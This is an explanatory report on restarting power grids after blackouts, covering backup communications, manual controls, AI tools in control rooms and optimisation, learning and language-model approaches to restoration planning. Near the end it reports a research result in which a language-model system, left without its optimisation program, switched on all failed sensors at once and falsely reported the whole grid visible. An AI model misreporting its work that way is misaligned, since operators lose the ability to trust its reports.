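Losing SCADA makes voice communication more important, but the same failure can affect both. All eight companies had several ways to call power stations, neighbours and field crews. They worried that mobile networks would be overloaded. They also doubted satellite phones, because many organisations would compete for limited capacity and the delay makes conversation awkward.

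Most of the companies preferred to own the equipment they would depend on. Those with field crews had their own radio or other wireless systems to back up landlines. FERC recommends checking that backup systems can handle the much heavier traffic of a restart, and using them in drills. The drills are perhaps more useful, because a crew that has only tested a satellite phone by switching it on may struggle to take a long switching instruction over it.

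#### Backup power

All eight companies had backup generators at their control centres, data centres and main communications sites. Their substations typically had batteries that lasted eight hours or more, and crews would switch off whatever they could to make the batteries last longer. Some companies had also installed generators at every substation on their restoration paths.

Generators need fuel, which companies usually secure through contracts for priority deliveries. One company found that such a contract would not help if the depot had no power to pump diesel into the delivery truck, or if the truck was stuck behind an electric garage door. FERC recommends that companies ensure critical substations have backup power that lasts longer than a normal battery.

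#### Analysis and training

The companies could replace some of their lost software with simpler tools. Most had a spreadsheet to track the load and reserves in each island. At some, engineers could type field readings into an offline model, which doesn't take live data from SCADA, and simulate the next switching step. FERC suggests also keeping laminated paper copies of the spreadsheets in case no computer is available.

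FERC recommends that companies review these tools, let support staff practise setting them up, and run restoration drills without SCADA or the EMS. Only a few of the eight companies had run such drills, which is the main reason to doubt their assurances. A company can run one on an ordinary simulator by turning off the operators' displays and remote controls. The operators then give instructions by phone, and a trainer enters each step into the simulator to see whether it would have worked.

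The few companies that had tried this saw a need for security escorts for crews, refresher training for people in unfamiliar roles, and better forms for recording readings. They would probably not have thought of these small improvements by checking that a backup control room works, which is the test EOP-008 requires each year. NATF's *Bulk Electric Systems Operations absent Energy Management System* (2017), written by people in the US transmission industry, considers the worse case of losing both the main and backup control systems. It calls the solution a "spare tire", a basic substitute that keeps the grid running until the proper system returns.

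### A US programme on manual controls

The attack in Ukraine also influenced Congress. The Securing Energy Infrastructure Act became law in December 2019 as part of that year's defence bill. Its sponsors, Senators Angus King and Jim Risch, argued that simpler controls had helped Ukraine recover and that the US grid might be more exposed because it relied more on digital equipment.

The act set up a two-year pilot programme at the national laboratories that energy companies could join voluntarily. Researchers were to look for new kinds of weaknesses in industrial control systems and study ways to isolate the most important equipment from attack. The options included analogue controls, which work without software, and physical controls that a person has to operate on site. A working group had to turn the findings into a national strategy.

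The Department of Energy published that strategy in June 2022. It promotes "cyber-informed engineering", which means designing equipment so that a successful attack can't cause the worst physical damage. A manual switch or a mechanical limit can be part of such a design. But the strategy is guidance and doesn't require grid companies to install or keep manual controls.

No trial from the programme appears to show whether manual controls shorten a restart. The controls would probably help most at substations on a cranking path, where a crew must be able to open and close breakers even if the digital equipment is dead. The benefit would still depend on someone reaching the site and knowing what to do.

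### Would an AI assistant work during a blackout?

Nobody appears to have published a test of an AI assistant in a real blackout. It is possible to say what such software would need, though, and to compare this with what companies expect to have. The answer depends a good deal on where the software runs:

| What the assistant needs | Software on the company's own computers | Software in an outside data centre |
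|---|---|---|
| Power | The control centre's backup generators, while fuel lasts | The data centre's generators, or a live grid elsewhere |
| Connection to operators | The building's own network | Outside lines that need power along the whole route |
| Computing | Only the servers already installed | Plenty, if the connection holds |
| Grid readings | SCADA where it works, otherwise phone reports entered by hand | The same readings, sent over one more link |
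| Grid model | Studies and models saved on site | Whatever the company last uploaded |

Power is probably the easiest of these needs to meet on site. A server that can run a large language model may draw about 10 kilowatts. A diesel generator would burn roughly 70 litres of fuel a day to supply that, plus some more for cooling. A control centre with backup generators can supply that if the server and its cooling are connected to the backup supply. Smaller programs for forecasting or calculating power flows need much less power.

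An outside data centre may still have power, especially if it is hundreds of miles from the blackout, but the control room may be unable to reach it. The telecommunications equipment between them also needs electricity, and much of it may be running on batteries. A second line helps only if it avoids the exchange that failed. After a suspected cyberattack, the company might deliberately cut its outside connections, which would make the assistant unavailable even though everything was working.

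Running the software on site doesn't supply missing data. The state estimator and the what-if analysis are no help early in a restart, so an assistant that relies on them for grid data would have no valid input. One that reads SCADA directly would lose data from more substations as their batteries ran down.

An assistant could instead use an offline model, as the engineers in FERC's study would. Saved restoration studies cover the planned path and sometimes the alternatives. Staff would have to correct the model for damaged lines, missing generators and the real position of each breaker. If they recorded a closed breaker as open, the software might recommend energising a line that seemed to have no load but was connected to a neighbourhood. An experienced operator could make the same mistake from the same report, but might remember that the breaker had given false readings before.

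Sorting the phone reports is a more promising use for a language model. It could transcribe calls, put readings in a table and flag cases where two crews report different positions for the same breaker. FERC wanted companies to consider tools for managing field data long before such models existed. The software would have to run on site to be dependable, and someone would have to check the transcripts, since confusing two breaker numbers could endanger a crew.

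The assistant would become more useful as the restart progressed. Once substations have power again, their readings return and the data links recover. FERC also found that operators need online analysis more in these later stages. In the first hours, operators would have to decide which readings to believe, which breakers to open and which source to start from, with little or no help from the assistant. Even after years of successful daily use, a company's operators could still have to make these decisions themselves during a blackout.

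## What does AI do in grid control rooms now?

In grid control rooms, AI mostly forecasts, sorts information and makes suggestions. No published account appears to describe machine-learning software that switches lines or changes generators' output on a transmission grid without a person's approval. Many companies still describe their more ambitious tools as prototypes or future possibilities.

AI can weaken operators' restart skills only by taking over work that gives them practice. Conventional software took over much of that work decades ago.

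### Hand work that conventional software took over

Early dispatchers watched a frequency meter and phoned power stations to ask for more or less output. Automatic generation control now does this job. Every few seconds it calculates the area control error (ACE), which measures how far an area is from meeting its own share of supply. In simplified form:

ACE = (N_A − N_S) − 10B(F_A − F_S)

N_A and N_S are the actual and scheduled net flows out of the area in MW, and F_A and F_S are the actual and scheduled frequencies. B is a negative number that sets how many megawatts the area should contribute for each 0.1 Hz change in frequency. Suppose B is −100, the area exports 50 MW less than scheduled, and frequency is 59.98 Hz instead of 60. The ACE is then −50 − 20 = −70 MW, so the software signals generators to increase output by about 70 MW.

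Another program, economic dispatch, works out the cheapest way to divide the output among generators. Suppose two generators must together supply 400 MW. One more megawatt-hour costs 20 + 0.1P dollars from the first and 30 + 0.05P from the second, where P is each generator's output in MW. The total cost is lowest when the two costs are equal, because otherwise shifting a megawatt to the cheaper unit would save money. Here, both are $40 when each generator produces 200 MW. Dispatchers once used slide rules and tables for this. In US electricity markets, software now solves a much larger version about every five minutes, accounting for the limits of the lines.

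State estimators have also run for decades without machine learning, according to *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024), a report from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory. In transmission control rooms they usually finish within 60 seconds and solve about 99.9% of cases.

These programs follow equations that engineers wrote, whereas machine-learning software derives its rules from past data. The difference matters when someone has to check an answer, but an operator who no longer adjusts generators by hand loses practice with either kind.

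In a more recent example, PJM (2026) describes software that runs every 15 minutes and looks for ways to reroute power by opening or closing breakers. Operators at PJM and the transmission owners traditionally found these options by hand. The software checks whether each option is workable and recommends some of them, and PJM and the transmission owners decide whether to use them. PJM doesn't call this software AI. But finding another route through the grid is close to what an operator has to do when a cranking path fails, so operators could lose some useful practice even in a control room without AI.

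### Expectations in 2024

Grid companies were interested in AI in 2024 but cautious about it. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls AI's potential enormous but warns that companies will take time to realise it. PJM was still learning from experiments, and the paper lists five needs a company must meet before it can deploy AI and keep it working.

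*A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks* (Marot, 2024), which draws on a survey of 110 experts, concludes that grid companies need to change how they do research and development if they want faster progress without weaker testing. Marot works for RTE, the French grid company. In mid-2024, CIGRE finished a technical brochure on machine learning in grid operation, after a working group had spent more than two years on it. The reasons for the work included data overload and the growing mental load on operators.

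These sources are better evidence of specialists' hopes than of what control rooms were using. Since then, one large US grid company has reportedly put a language-model assistant into daily use, and researchers have begun to demonstrate tools that explain alarms.

### Forecasting

Forecasting is the best-documented everyday use. ERCOT, which manages about 90% of the electric load in Texas, has built two forecasting tools into its systems, according to its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). One forecasts how much energy the grid's batteries will hold, and the other forecasts demand from large customers that can quickly change how much power they use.

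Both tools update every hour. They forecast the next two hours in five-minute steps, and the next day and week in hourly steps. The main forecast is the average of seven machine-learning models. ERCOT runs an additional deep-learning model for some extreme weather. This is sensible because most machine-learning models do worse in rare events, as Choi and colleagues point out. Large blackouts are also more likely in these conditions.

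Britain's national grid operator, NESO, has also worked on machine-learning forecasts of solar output, with the non-profit Open Climate Fix.

Forecasts affect whether operators start generators. If the software predicts that batteries will be nearly empty by evening, an operator may call for another gas unit at lunchtime. The operator still makes that decision, but has little means of checking the prediction. Operators have probably lost little experience this way so far, because large batteries are fairly new to the Texas grid and nobody there had spent a career estimating their charge by hand.

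ERCOT also lists price-error detection among its current uses of machine learning, but it was still developing this tool in August 2025. The existing system used fixed rules and could miss a problem for more than six months. Early results for the new tool were good. It would help the staff who check market prices but have little effect on the operators who would restart the grid.

### Sorting and explaining alarms

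Alarms are an obvious target for AI because operators can receive far too many of them. Choi and colleagues estimate that transmission operators receive about 1,000 alarms on an average day, or one every minute and a half, but could have received more than 100,000 a day during Winter Storm Uri in Texas, or more than one every second. These are rough estimates based on the number of components in the Texas grid. Power companies have asked the vendors of energy management systems to fix the problem for more than a decade, without much progress.

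The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research organisation that works with power companies, has built an application called aLLarMa. EPRI (2026) presented it in a public webinar in March. An operator can ask it in plain English for information such as all the voltage alarms at a substation. The application searches the alarm records and a map of how the equipment is connected, then returns a table, a diagram and an explanation written by a language model. Novices get longer explanations than experts. The application can also find "chattering" alarms, which switch on and off repeatedly.

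The application keeps the grid data separate from the language model. A company can run it on its own server or even a laptop without an internet connection, which would remove one obstacle to using it in a blackout. EPRI claims that the design eliminates hallucinations (plausible but false statements), but a demonstration can't establish this. The model could still explain a correct table wrongly, for example by treating the consequence of a fault as its cause.

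In 2026 EPRI added basic suggested actions to the application, so it has begun to advise on alarms as well as explain them. It is available as a public demonstration, which is much weaker evidence than use by operators on shift. Choi's *Control Room of the Future* shows a similar dashboard called SEA-IT, funded by the US Department of Energy, which runs an AI model on site. There appears to be no published account of a transmission control room relying on either tool every day.

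### Reviewing planned outages in California

The clearest case of a language-model assistant in daily use is at CAISO, the California grid company. CAISO is the reliability coordinator for much of the western United States, and it reviews requests to take power stations and lines out of service, usually for maintenance. Reviewers check that the grid can do without the equipment and that the outage won't conflict with others.

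California ISO (CAISO) began piloting Genie, generative AI software from the US company OATI, in 2025. Smart Energy International's *California ISO pilots OATI's generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry* (2025) presented this as the first time a US grid operator had deployed AI to streamline its processes. That may be true of generative AI, but it overlooks the earlier use of AI in forecasting. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reported that in July CAISO staff were testing four "agents", separate programs with different jobs, one at a time because AI can hallucinate. They hoped to integrate the pilot by December.

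Khuhro says in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, an account of a 2026 conference panel, that the software is now in production. CAISO receives more than 500 new requests for generation outages and 200 for transmission outages each day, and about 3,000 outages are active at any time. Reviewing each day of outages takes around 40 hours of staff time. Each night, the software analyses more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes. It compares them with past outages, checks the modelling and market effects, and flags anything unusual before the reviewers start work.

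Other agents cite sources when they answer questions about operating procedures, and monitor critical outages as conditions change. Reviewers can see the evidence behind each recommendation and make the final decision.

Khuhro is a senior vice-president at OATI, which sells the software, and CAISO doesn't appear to have published the figures itself. The figures also measure speed rather than accuracy. Khuhro doesn't report how many of the 40 hours the software saves, how often reviewers overrule it, or how many problems it misses. When someone at the panel asked about missed problems, the answer was to test the software against older methods and keep people as a second line of defence. Reviewers will catch fewer of those problems if they spend most of their time on the requests that the software has flagged.

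This shifts some routine judgment to software, which now does much of the first reading of outage requests and influences what people look at. People still approve the outages. Most of the work takes place before the day of operation, and the published account doesn't suggest that the software dispatches generators or switches lines. The people who review outages may not be the ones who would run a restart. Where they are the same people, they could lose a useful habit, because reading hundreds of requests is one way to learn which lines are often out and which stations depend on them.

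### How eGridGPT would advise an operator

An assistant for real-time operation would take on more of the reasoning. One example is eGridGPT, a US national laboratory project that Choi and colleagues describe in some detail.

An operator worried about a heavily loaded line might ask the assistant what would happen if another line failed. A language model can't answer this from its training data, which doesn't include the present state of the grid. The assistant therefore includes an "orchestrator", which links the model to live data and to the engineering programs the control room already uses.

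The orchestrator writes a short program to collect the right files and run a transient analysis, a simulation of the seconds after a fault. If the simulation shows one outage leading to others, the orchestrator writes another program to test remedies, such as changing the output of several generators or opening or closing a breaker.

Each remedy is then tested in a digital twin, a working copy of the grid's model and measurements. The laboratory's version uses commercial EMS software. Its model of the western US grid has 8,387 substations and 3,526 generating units, and can replay years of real operating data. A remedy that overloads another line in this simulation should not reach the operator as a recommendation.

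The assistant would show the remaining options on a display built for that question, with the reasons for each. This could be a relief to operators, who have an average of eight monitors at their desks in addition to the large wall displays. The operator reviews the options, changes or rejects them if necessary, gives the instruction and checks the result.

The simulation is a valuable safeguard because its results come from the physics of the grid rather than from a language model's prediction of plausible text. But it depends on an accurate model of the grid. In one of the report's examples, measurements show 58 MW flowing on a line whose breakers are recorded as open. Either the measurements or the breaker record must be wrong, and a digital twin that copies the error may make an unsafe action appear safe. The simulation also tests only the remedies the assistant proposes, so it can't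 reveal better ones.

Human approval can mean very different amounts of thinking. Choi and colleagues break an operator's decision into eight steps:

1. Collect the data.
2. Work out what the readings mean.
3. Compare them with what should be happening.
4. Consider what could happen next.
5. Find the procedure that applies.
6. Weigh the options.
7. Act.
8. Check the result.

An assistant like eGridGPT could do most of the first five steps and part of the sixth. The operator would still approve every action, but might do so without having worked through the problem.

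The 2024 report presents eGridGPT as a research platform and gives no example of a control room using it in live operation. *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), slides from the same laboratory under its new name, NLR, lists "deference to expertise" and a "reluctance to simplify" among the principles of reliable organisations. Reluctance to simplify will be difficult to reconcile with a tool meant to reduce what operators have to look at.

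### Switching orders and automatic action

A switching order is a sequence of steps for opening and closing particular breakers. There appears to be no documented case of AI drafting these orders for daily use in a transmission control room. In one paper, ERCOT discusses language models that could recommend actions in an emergency, including cutting off customers, but only as a possible future use. It also warns that language models lack safety guardrails and are not adapted to physical principles.

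Automatic action on the grid is common, but it comes from conventional relays, governors and automatic generation control. These systems act without an operator approving each action because there wouldn't be time.

Researchers have given machine-learning programs similar freedom in simulations. RTE has run public competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network, in which programs learn by trial and error to keep a simulated grid working. One edition also tested whether a program could warn a human operator when it was likely to fail. That ability is useful to measure, but no customers could lose power in these simulations if a program made a bad decision.

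AI has not clearly displaced the older optimisation software either. EPRI ran a competition, due to close in March 2026, on deciding which power stations to start and when. The competition used Irish grid data to find out which AI methods could speed up the conventional calculation while keeping the results accurate.

Several practical obstacles have slowed adoption. ERCOT describes much of its data as incomplete, inconsistent and hard to reach. It has traditionally hired people for their knowledge of power systems, so few of them are ready to build machine-learning tools. North American cybersecurity rules also limit its use of cloud computing. Operators hesitate to trust software when they can't see the reasons for its advice. Money and better software could remove most of these obstacles, so adoption may not stay slow.

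### Who may decide

North American rules require certified people to staff the real-time control desks. NERC also defines an "operating instruction" as a command from operating personnel, so an AI recommendation doesn't become one until a person issues it.

Still, these rules protect human judgment less than they may appear to. They have long coexisted with automatic generation control, so they don't require a person to make every adjustment. They also don't cover how an operator reaches a decision, so an instruction can be valid whether the operator studied the problem for ten minutes or accepted the first suggestion on the screen.

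Training could make up for some of this. PJM's system operators get eight weeks of training a year, including simulations and regular tests, according to its *What Happens in the Control Room*. That is far more than the restoration rules require. For the software, Choi and colleagues suggest standards, independent audits, and performance benchmarks that include passing NERC's operator exam. An exam pass would be weak evidence on its own, because language models can be good at written exams and this one doesn't test whether the software can handle a false breaker reading.

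The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act regulates the software more directly. It classes AI as high-risk if the maker intends it to be a safety component in managing and operating the electricity supply. Such a component performs a safety function, or endangers people or property if it fails. A program that disconnects equipment to prevent damage would probably qualify, but an ordinary demand forecast probably would not. Assistants are harder to classify because the Act exempts some systems on its high-risk list that only do preparatory work and pose no significant risk, and companies may disagree about whether sorting alarms in an emergency is preparatory.

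Makers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can understand the systems' limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. The design must also help people stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on them. Companies that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but The National Law Review reported that July, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had postponed the Act's high-risk duties. For uses that the Act lists directly, including electricity supply, they now start on 2 December 2027. Even then, the Act will require people who can oversee the software, and those people may not be able to do the work when it is unavailable.

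### How much judgment has moved

The change looks quite different depending on whether one counts all automation or only AI:

| Routine task | Who or what does it now | Does AI do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct frequency from moment to moment | Governors and automatic generation control | No |
| Divide output among generators | Optimisation software, with operators able to intervene | No |
| Work out the state of the grid | State estimator, with engineers correcting the model | No |
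| Forecast demand, weather effects and battery charge | Software, with people using the results | Often |
| Interpret alarms | Operators | In demonstrations |
| Review planned outages | Staff, with AI reports at CAISO | Partly, at CAISO |
| Find ways to reroute power | Operators, with search software at PJM | PJM doesn't describe it as AI |
| Approve switching and emergency action | Operators | No documented case |

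AI has taken over little of the routine judgment that operators exercised a few years ago. Conventional automation has taken over much more, including the continuous control of frequency, which operators have to manage far more directly during a restart. After the April 2025 blackout, operators in Spain worked for about eleven and a half hours without the software that normally shares frequency corrections among generating companies. Their success is some evidence that people can keep a skill they rarely use, but not strong evidence, because the French grid steadied the frequency for many of those hours.

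The work left to operators is mostly deciding which alarms matter, whether a reading makes sense, and what to do when the usual route is unavailable. They need the same skills in the first hours of a restart. The newer assistants are designed to help with these decisions, so operators who use them could lose more of the practice they need for a restart than they lost to better forecasts, even if a person still approves every action.

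## Can software plan or carry out a restoration?

Software can work out a good order for restarting a grid if it has an accurate record of what has failed and what still works. Researchers have shown this mainly on small simulated grids. Carrying out the restart is harder. Automatic equipment already reconnects customers on local networks, but only when the high-voltage grid that supplies those networks is live.

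### Turning a restart into a calculation

Engineers can treat a restoration as an optimisation problem, in which a program searches for the best plan within set limits. The plan specifies when to start each power station, energise each line and reconnect each block of load. The program might maximise the energy customers receive or minimise the time until everyone has power. The limits cover the available starting power, when stations can start, and how far voltage and frequency may move.

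Sun, Liu and Zhang (2011), in *Optimal Generator Start-Up Strategy for Bulk Power System Restoration*, concentrated on the order in which to start power stations. In simplified form, their program tries to

maximise Σ (G_i − S_i)

G_i is the energy that station i could generate by the end of the restoration period, and S_i is the energy it takes from the grid to start. A station generates nothing while it warms up, then increases its output steadily to its maximum and stays there. G_i therefore depends mostly on when the station starts.

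The running stations must always be able to supply the power that the starting stations draw. Some stations have a latest start time, after which they become unavailable for much longer, typically because the boiler has cooled. Others have an earliest start time, because they can't accept outside power straight after the collapse.

The test grid in the paper has ten generators, and only one of them can start without outside power. The other nine could start in 362,880 different orders. Checking every order becomes impractical on larger grids, so Sun and colleagues rewrote the problem using yes-or-no decisions and straight-line relationships, which is called a mixed-integer linear program. Standard solvers can handle this form efficiently by discarding whole groups of plans that provably can't beat the best one found so far.

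After the start-up program calculates an order, a second program looks for a path to each station, and a third checks voltage and other limits. If a line is out of service or the voltage would go too high, the start-up program adds that as a restriction and calculates a new order. Sun and colleagues caution that their mathematical guarantee of the best plan no longer holds once the program adds these restrictions.

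### Which station should start first?

The best order for restarting power stations depends on the objective. Suppose a 20 MW hydroelectric unit can start without outside power, and two other stations need its power to start. Station B needs 15 MW and produces 100 MW after one hour. Station C needs 20 MW and produces 400 MW after three hours, but its startup must begin within two hours. The hydro unit can't start both at once.

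| Hours since the restart began | Output of B and C if B starts first | Output of B and C if C starts first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 MW | 0 MW |
| 1 to 3 | 100 MW | 0 MW |
| 3 to 4 | 100 MW | 400 MW |
| 4 to 6 | 500 MW | 500 MW |
| Energy by hour six | 1,300 MWh | 1,400 MWh |

Both plans use 75 MWh for starting, so subtracting it doesn't change which is better. A program that maximises energy over six hours will start C first. If someone sets the period to three hours, it will start B first, because C would have produced nothing by then. The two plans will have produced the same amount of energy after 3 hours and 40 minutes.

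Starting C first leaves the grid on the hydro unit alone for three hours, with all 20 MW going to C's pumps and fans and none left for reserve, customers or a nuclear station. If the hydro unit trips in the third hour, operators have to start again after C's deadline has passed. Assuming such a trip would lose the full 1,400 MWh and starting B first would avoid the risk entirely, starting B first would give more energy on average if the chance of a trip were above about 7%.

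Starting B first is also risky, because if B takes more than two hours to produce power instead of one, C misses its deadline and the total by hour six falls below 400 MWh. An operator who has just heard that B's crew is short-staffed might reasonably start C first. Planners can include these risks in the objective, but they still have to estimate how likely each failure is and decide how much energy they would give up to avoid it.

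Researchers also disagree about what a restoration plan should optimise. Zou and colleagues minimise restoration time. Virginillo and colleagues maximise the energy customers receive, and argue against minimising cost because normal electricity markets should not be running during a restoration. Both objectives are reasonable, but they can lead to different plans, and operators who receive only the finished plan may not realise that someone has already chosen the objective for them.

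### Adding frequency to the plan

A plan can stay within every limit on starting power and still black out an island, because each new block of load makes the frequency dip. Virginillo and colleagues showed this on a simulated grid with nine buses and three generators. Their first program did not account for the dips and produced a plan in 2.4 seconds. The plan connected 185 MW of load to a single 200 MW generator before starting a second one. When they simulated connecting the first three blocks, frequency fell by more than 2 Hz, below their limit of 48 Hz.

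They then built the frequency calculation into the program. The new plan begins with smaller blocks, starts the second generator after three of them instead of five, and runs the island slightly above normal frequency to leave room for each dip. But planning 15 switching steps, enough for about 12 minutes of restoration, took 12.3 hours on a desktop computer, slightly longer than Portugal took to restore its whole transmission grid. A calculation that long would not help an operator whose plan had just failed, but Virginillo and colleagues point out that most restoration programs are for planning in advance, where a long calculation is acceptable.

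The calculation is slow partly because the number of possible orders grows quickly as equipment is added. Operators could switch on 20 pieces of equipment in about 2.4 quintillion different orders. Most of these are impossible, since a line can only take power from something already live. In a smaller version of the problem, with ten steps, this rule reduced about 70 billion orders to 240,800, but real grids have far more equipment.

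Zou and colleagues found a faster approach. The safe size of each block depends on which generators are running, and that depends on the plan. They estimate the safe sizes from the generators already committed, treat those sizes as fixed, and use a solver to plan several steps ahead. They keep only the first step, update the estimates and solve again.

On the paper's nine-bus test grid, a plan with no frequency limit produced frequency dips of more than 3 Hz. The 5% rule for load blocks still allowed dips of 2 Hz, while the new method kept them within its 1 Hz limit. These results are a reason for caution about the 5% rule, but one small simulated grid can't show how often the rule fails in practice.

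Adding a 10 MW, 50 MWh battery shortened the simulated restoration from 94 minutes to 50. The plan times the battery's charging and discharging to offset each new load. Frequency sometimes fell slightly below the limit because the method only approximates the battery's effect.

Neither program includes voltage limits yet, which is a serious omission for long cranking paths. A company would have to check the plan with other software before using it.

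### EPRI's planning tools

EPRI has worked on restoration software for decades. One early project produced a knowledge-based tool that used stored expert rules to guide operators in restarting generators. Sun, Liu and Chu later converted that approach into an optimisation problem in *Optimal Generator Start-Up Strategy for Power System Restoration*. One reason to do so is that a large set of rules is hard to maintain as the grid changes.

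EPRI also funded a method that lets planners assemble a restoration from standard parts. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2011), in *Computation of Milestones for Decision Support During System Restoration*, define six "milestones":

1. Start a blackstart unit and the stations it supplies.
2. Establish the transmission grid.
3. Form an electrical island.
4. Synchronise islands.
5. Serve load in an area.
6. Connect to a neighbouring system.

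A planner chooses and orders the milestones to suit the grid, and the software works out the details of each. To find a cranking path, it uses the kind of algorithm that finds the shortest route on a road map. It measures each line by its charging current instead of its length, so it favours paths that raise the voltage less. It also adds a large penalty for each transformer, because a path with many transformers has a greater risk of ferroresonance, a damaging interaction between a transformer's core and the capacitance of a line.

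Hou and colleagues tested the method on a simplified 200-bus model of the western North American grid and on the system of Hawaiian Electric, where one of them worked. EPRI has since used the milestone approach in a planning program called System Restoration Navigator.

Programs like this are valuable well before a blackout. North American rules don't require engineers to simulate alternatives to the planned route, and doing so by hand takes a lot of time. With suitable software, an engineer can remove a line or a station from the model and see whether a workable plan remains. When something fails, operators would then have alternatives that engineers have already studied.

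Operators appear to use such software much less often during a live restoration. Sun and colleagues wrote in 2011 that almost no decision-support tool for restoration was widely used in transmission control rooms. In 2026, Virginillo and colleagues still called advanced optimisation tools uncommon, but they cited a CIGRE report from 2017, so some companies may have adopted the tools since then.

### Programs that learn from simulated blackouts

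Reinforcement learning is a different approach, in which a program learns by trial and error. It takes an action in a simulated grid, receives a score and adjusts its future choices. Training can take a long time, but the trained program can then choose an action quickly, without solving the whole problem again.

*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) describes an example restoration program that takes in renewable output, customer load, battery charge and the spare capacity of generators, and is scored on how much load it restores. The review found little research on restoration that used "safe" reinforcement learning, which builds limits into the learning process. Extreme weather is a particular difficulty because there are few real events to learn from.

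A program that learns by trial and error can't be allowed to make mistakes on a real grid, so researchers restrict what it may do. *Dual-Head Physics-Informed Graph Decision Transformer for Distribution System Restoration* (2025) uses a "mask" to remove forbidden actions, such as closing a switch that would create a loop, before the program chooses. *Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization for Power Distribution System Restoration* (2025) divides the work among several learning programs. A simulator calculates the power flows on all three phases of the local network after every switching action.

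In *Event-Driven Deep RL Dispatcher for Post-Storm Distribution System Restoration*, Amani, Ardali and Kargarian (2026) trained a program to assign repair crews after storms. Its inputs are the state of the equipment, travel and repair times, and which crews are free. They report that it left less demand unsupplied than mixed-integer programs did, restored critical loads sooner and reduced travel.

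A learned program could beat a solver designed to find the best plan because it is quick enough to revise its choice whenever new information arrives. A solver's plan is the best only for the information it had when it started, and after a storm that information changes with every report from the field. The same speed would be useful in a black start.

These learning programs work on local networks, and restarting a transmission grid adds further difficulties. Zou and colleagues note that earlier reinforcement-learning work on local restoration was fast but lacked the explicit frequency limits a transmission black start needs. Without those limits, a program can learn to restore hospitals in the right order but not how much load a single cold generator can accept.

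### Language models with a power-flow check

A language model can suggest restoration steps without special training and explain them in ordinary English. It can also suggest closing a switch that doesn't exist. Chowdhury and Li (2026), in *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration*, therefore surround the model with conventional software. Their system repeats five steps:

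1. A program lists the actions available: reconnect a load, repair a line, close a switch to another part of the network or start a local generator.
2. It ranks them by how much load they would restore, how much more load they would bring within reach, and whether they would help a critical customer.
3. The language model, GPT-5.4, uses the highest-ranked actions to write four to six plans, each with three to six actions.
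4. A simulator tries each plan on a copy of the network. After every action, it runs an AC power flow, which calculates voltages and line flows. It marks the plan as unworkable if the calculation has no solution, voltage leaves the range from 95% to 105%, or a line is overloaded.
5. The model picks a plan from the results, but the system carries out only the first action before starting again.

Chowdhury and Li compared this system with two reinforcement-learning programs and a tree search, which explores possible sequences of actions within a fixed budget. They ran 25 test scenarios on each of three networks, with 33, 69 and 118 buses. On the largest network, with ten actions allowed, the language-model system scored 3.23 for restored load weighted by priority, compared with 2.47 for tree search and 2.18 for the better learning program. With 15 actions, tree search nearly matched the language-model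 system, scoring 4.47 to its 4.63, while the learning program scored 3.48.

The comparison leaves out an exact solver and human operators, so it is unclear how close any of these plans came to the best possible one, or whether an experienced person would have done better. The test also counts each repair as a single action, the same as closing a switch, even though a crew may need hours to repair a line. An AC power flow calculates the state the network settles into, so it doesn't show a frequency dip beforehand.

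Speed may be a problem too. A 15-action run on the largest network took about 48 minutes on average, or more than three minutes per action. That may be fast enough when a crew has to drive to each switch, but it is slow for an operator trying to save an unstable island.

#### Does the language model improve the plan?

*Explainable Post-Disaster Grid Observability Recovery Using Human-Oversight Agentic LLMs* (Arka, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model a smaller role. The system restores failed sensors, which operators need to see the state of the grid, but doesn't reconnect customers. A conventional optimisation program chooses which sensors to repair. The language model calls that program, explains its answer and responds to questions. A person can approve or change each step.

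On a 57-bus test grid with 70% of the sensors out, the system needed no more steps than the same optimisation program without the language model. With 90% out, it needed about 8% more steps on average, and about 22% of runs didn't finish. Some of these stopped because the language model ended them when progress stalled, or because it reached its output limit. In two test cases, all eight of the system's explanations matched the reasoning a person had written for the same steps. This comparison tested the explanations' accuracy but not whether they helped operators.

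Performance was much worse without the optimisation program. One version switched on all the failed sensors at once and reported that the whole grid was visible. This is a strong reason to leave the calculation to conventional software. A company that only wants a repair order can run the optimisation program alone and avoid the unfinished runs.

It is also unclear whether several language-model agents work better than one. Chowdhury and Li found that dividing the work among separate agents increased restored load by about 26% on average. *RestoreBench* (2026) found that it raised costs without consistently improving results, but it tested a different task. Its models receive 46 cases in which a power-flow calculation fails to reach a solution, and must correct the simulated grid until it does. An engineer using an offline model during a blackout might face this problem, but solving it doesn't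 restore any supply.

### Automatic restoration on local networks

Many distributors already use software that automatically locates a fault on a local network, isolates it and restores supply around it. Suppose a line serves 3,000 customers in three equal sections, and a tree falls on the middle one. Sensors detect a surge of current towards the fault in the first section but not in the last, so the controller opens the switches on both sides of the middle section. It then closes the main breaker to restore the first thousand customers. If a neighbouring line has enough spare capacity, the controller closes a switch to supply the last thousand from there, leaving only the customers in the middle waiting for a crew.

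The controller can do this quickly because the problem is small and the live grid keeps the frequency steady. After a total blackout, the neighbouring line is dead too, so the scheme has nowhere to get power. Operators may need to turn the scheme off during a black start so it doesn't reconnect customers before the island can supply them.

A local network with its own batteries could start without the wider grid. *Stochastic Black Start Resource Allocation to Enable Dynamic Formation of Networked Microgrids* (2025) describes software that helps planners decide where to put such batteries. In its worst simulated case, a winter outage, three batteries begin the restart at 8:45 and form three separate islands by 9:00. Without them, the network would stay dark until the transmission grid returns at 13:00. Some sections still have to wait for the transmission grid.

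Britain's Distributed ReStart project took automation closer to a real black start. The national grid operator, now called NESO, ran it with the network company SP Energy Networks and the consultancy TNEI. They wanted to restart the grid from generators on local networks, starting with one "anchor" generator and expanding a powered island outwards and up to higher voltages. Operators would find it hard to balance many small generators by phone, so the project developed an automatic controller for the island. When a block of load comes on, the controller can adjust fast-acting equipment such as batteries or load banks, which are large heaters whose power use can be varied.

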